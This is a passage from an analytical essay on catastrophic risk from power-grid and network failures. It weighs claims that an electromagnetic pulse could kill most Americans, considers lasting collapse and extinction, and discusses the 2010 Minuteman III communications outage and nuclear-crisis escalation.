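Later versions made the figure sound like the result of a study. According to Power Magazine, James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told senators that one estimate was two-thirds dead and another was 90 per cent, and credited the commission's 2008 report. But when Graham presented that report at the 2008 hearing and Bartlett asked him about the figure, Graham offered only the comparison with the past. Lowell Wood, another member of the commission, was less specific, speaking of "tens of millions, perhaps a great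 deal more" in testimony quoted in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*.

Graham's comparison is a weak basis for the number. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but its land could have fed more. Wood compared life after an attack to the 1880s, when the country had at least 50 million people. In the yield study, North American harvests also fall by only about half, rather than nine-tenths.

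This does not prove that the 90 per cent figure is too high, because people can starve in New York while grain rots in Kansas. But anyone defending the figure would need to estimate deaths from thirst, disease, violence and failed deliveries, which Graham did not do at the hearing. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) uses hurricane blackouts to question the common fear that a cyberattack on the grid would cause widespread unrest. However, people who lose power in a hurricane can usually expect help from outside, as in Puerto Rico.

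The claim also concerns a weapon that destroys equipment. Graham contrasted such an attack with the 2003 blackout, when protective devices saved the equipment. An electromagnetic pulse could destroy those devices, along with large transformers, which take a year or more to replace. A software fault could cause similar damage only if it made machines damage themselves. American engineers showed this was possible in a 2007 test, when they wrecked a diesel generator by sending it malicious commands. But an attacker would have to do the same to a great many machines of different designs.

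### Mass death, lasting collapse and extinction

Even if the claim were correct, 270 million deaths in 2008 would have been about 4 per cent of the world's population. That would be an appalling regional disaster, but the death toll would be less than half of the 10 per cent benchmark that Arnscheidt and his colleagues use for a global catastrophe. To reach that benchmark, the failure would have to cause famine on several continents at once.

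There is no obvious way for the loss of computers to cause human extinction. Farmers who work by hand with their own seed, herders, and people who live by hunting and fishing would lose medicines, phones and some imported food, but they could still produce much of what they eat because a computer failure does not poison soil or stop rain. If 99.9 per cent of humanity died, about eight million people would remain, which is probably more than were alive before the invention of farming. The survivors might be scattered and in danger from disease or violence.

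A lasting collapse is more plausible than extinction, but it would require several things to go wrong together. The failure would have to destroy equipment almost everywhere, since one surviving industrial region could make transformers and chips for the others. People would have to run out of working spares and fail to build simpler machines. The shortage would have to last until most of the people who knew how to run power stations and factories had died without training successors or leaving usable books.

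Recovery might be harder if, as some argue, the easily reached coal and oil are gone, but survivors would inherit hydroelectric dams, roads and a huge amount of refined metal. ALLFED lists a 2025 study on converting cars to generate electricity from wood gas for critical services. Such a car would not power a chip factory, but it might run a radio or a water pump, and repairs would have to start with small services like these. Manheim's fragile world hypothesis might still apply to a future society with no old equipment or skills to fall back on.

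### Network failures in a nuclear crisis

A network failure could do much more harm, and much faster, if it contributed to a nuclear war. It might block an order to stop, prevent leaders from calling one another, or disable a sensor in a way that looked like the start of an attack.

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. These were a ninth of America's land-based missiles, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that five underground control centres regularly sent each missile an electronic query about its condition. The queries fell out of sequence, overlapped and jammed the channel. An Air Force spokesman said one centre had apparently sent its queries out of turn (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*).

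Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board and found no sign of sabotage. The same type of part had failed at two other missile sites, according to Voice of America's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (2010), so a shared flaw could have caused a common-mode failure on a larger scale.

The Air Force told Associated Press (2010) that it never lost the ability to launch the missiles. KAS's *Loss of Control* emphasises instead that for nearly an hour the crews could not have detected or cancelled an unauthorised launch attempt. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) adds that the fault affected security systems at the missile sites. These statements are compatible, because a backup route for launch orders does not let the usual crews see what is happening. But losing the ability to cancel a launch matters only if somebody attempts one, and there is no evidence that anyone did.

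On a quiet Saturday, the crews had time to diagnose the fault and switch control, and the Air Force could send troops to inspect the sites. In a crisis, 45 minutes would be too long, because a Russian land-based missile would arrive in about 30. Before they knew the cause, commanders would have to decide whether it was a broken circuit board or the start of an attack.

In May 1967 a solar storm jammed all three of the American radars that watched for missiles coming over the Arctic. Air Force commanders suspected Soviet jamming, which they regarded as a possible act of war, and began preparing more aircraft. The Air Force's solar forecasters explained the interference in time, but they needed working communications to do so, and a wider network failure could have delayed their explanation.

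There are also reasons to expect such failures to end safely. Losing a sensor makes it harder to confirm an attack, so under the two-sensor rule a cautious leader should wait. Damaged communications can delay a launch order as well as an order to stop. Nuclear forces are better protected than civilian networks. Graham told Congress that the missiles, their bases and their communications were designed to withstand an electromagnetic pulse, though he had no data on how they would perform under the strongest pulses. He warned that the armed forces rely on civilian electricity, fuel and water, so a long outage could still weaken them.

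Nuclear war is still a more plausible route from a network failure to global catastrophe than direct collapse. Direct collapse requires damage in most of the world and many months of failed repairs, while a war could begin after a failure of less than an hour if a leader misread it during a crisis. A war could also do more harm to food production, which ALLFED's *Catastrophic Risks to Food* estimates could fall by up to about 90 per cent worldwide, roughly twice the loss in the study of farming without industry.

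The chance that any particular fault leads to war is nevertheless very small. Crises are rare, so a random fault would almost always happen on an ordinary day, as one did in 2010. Deliberate failures are more likely during a crisis, because a government that expects a war has a reason to disrupt its enemy's communications just before the fighting starts. Officers would therefore have good grounds for treating an accidental fault during a crisis as an attack.
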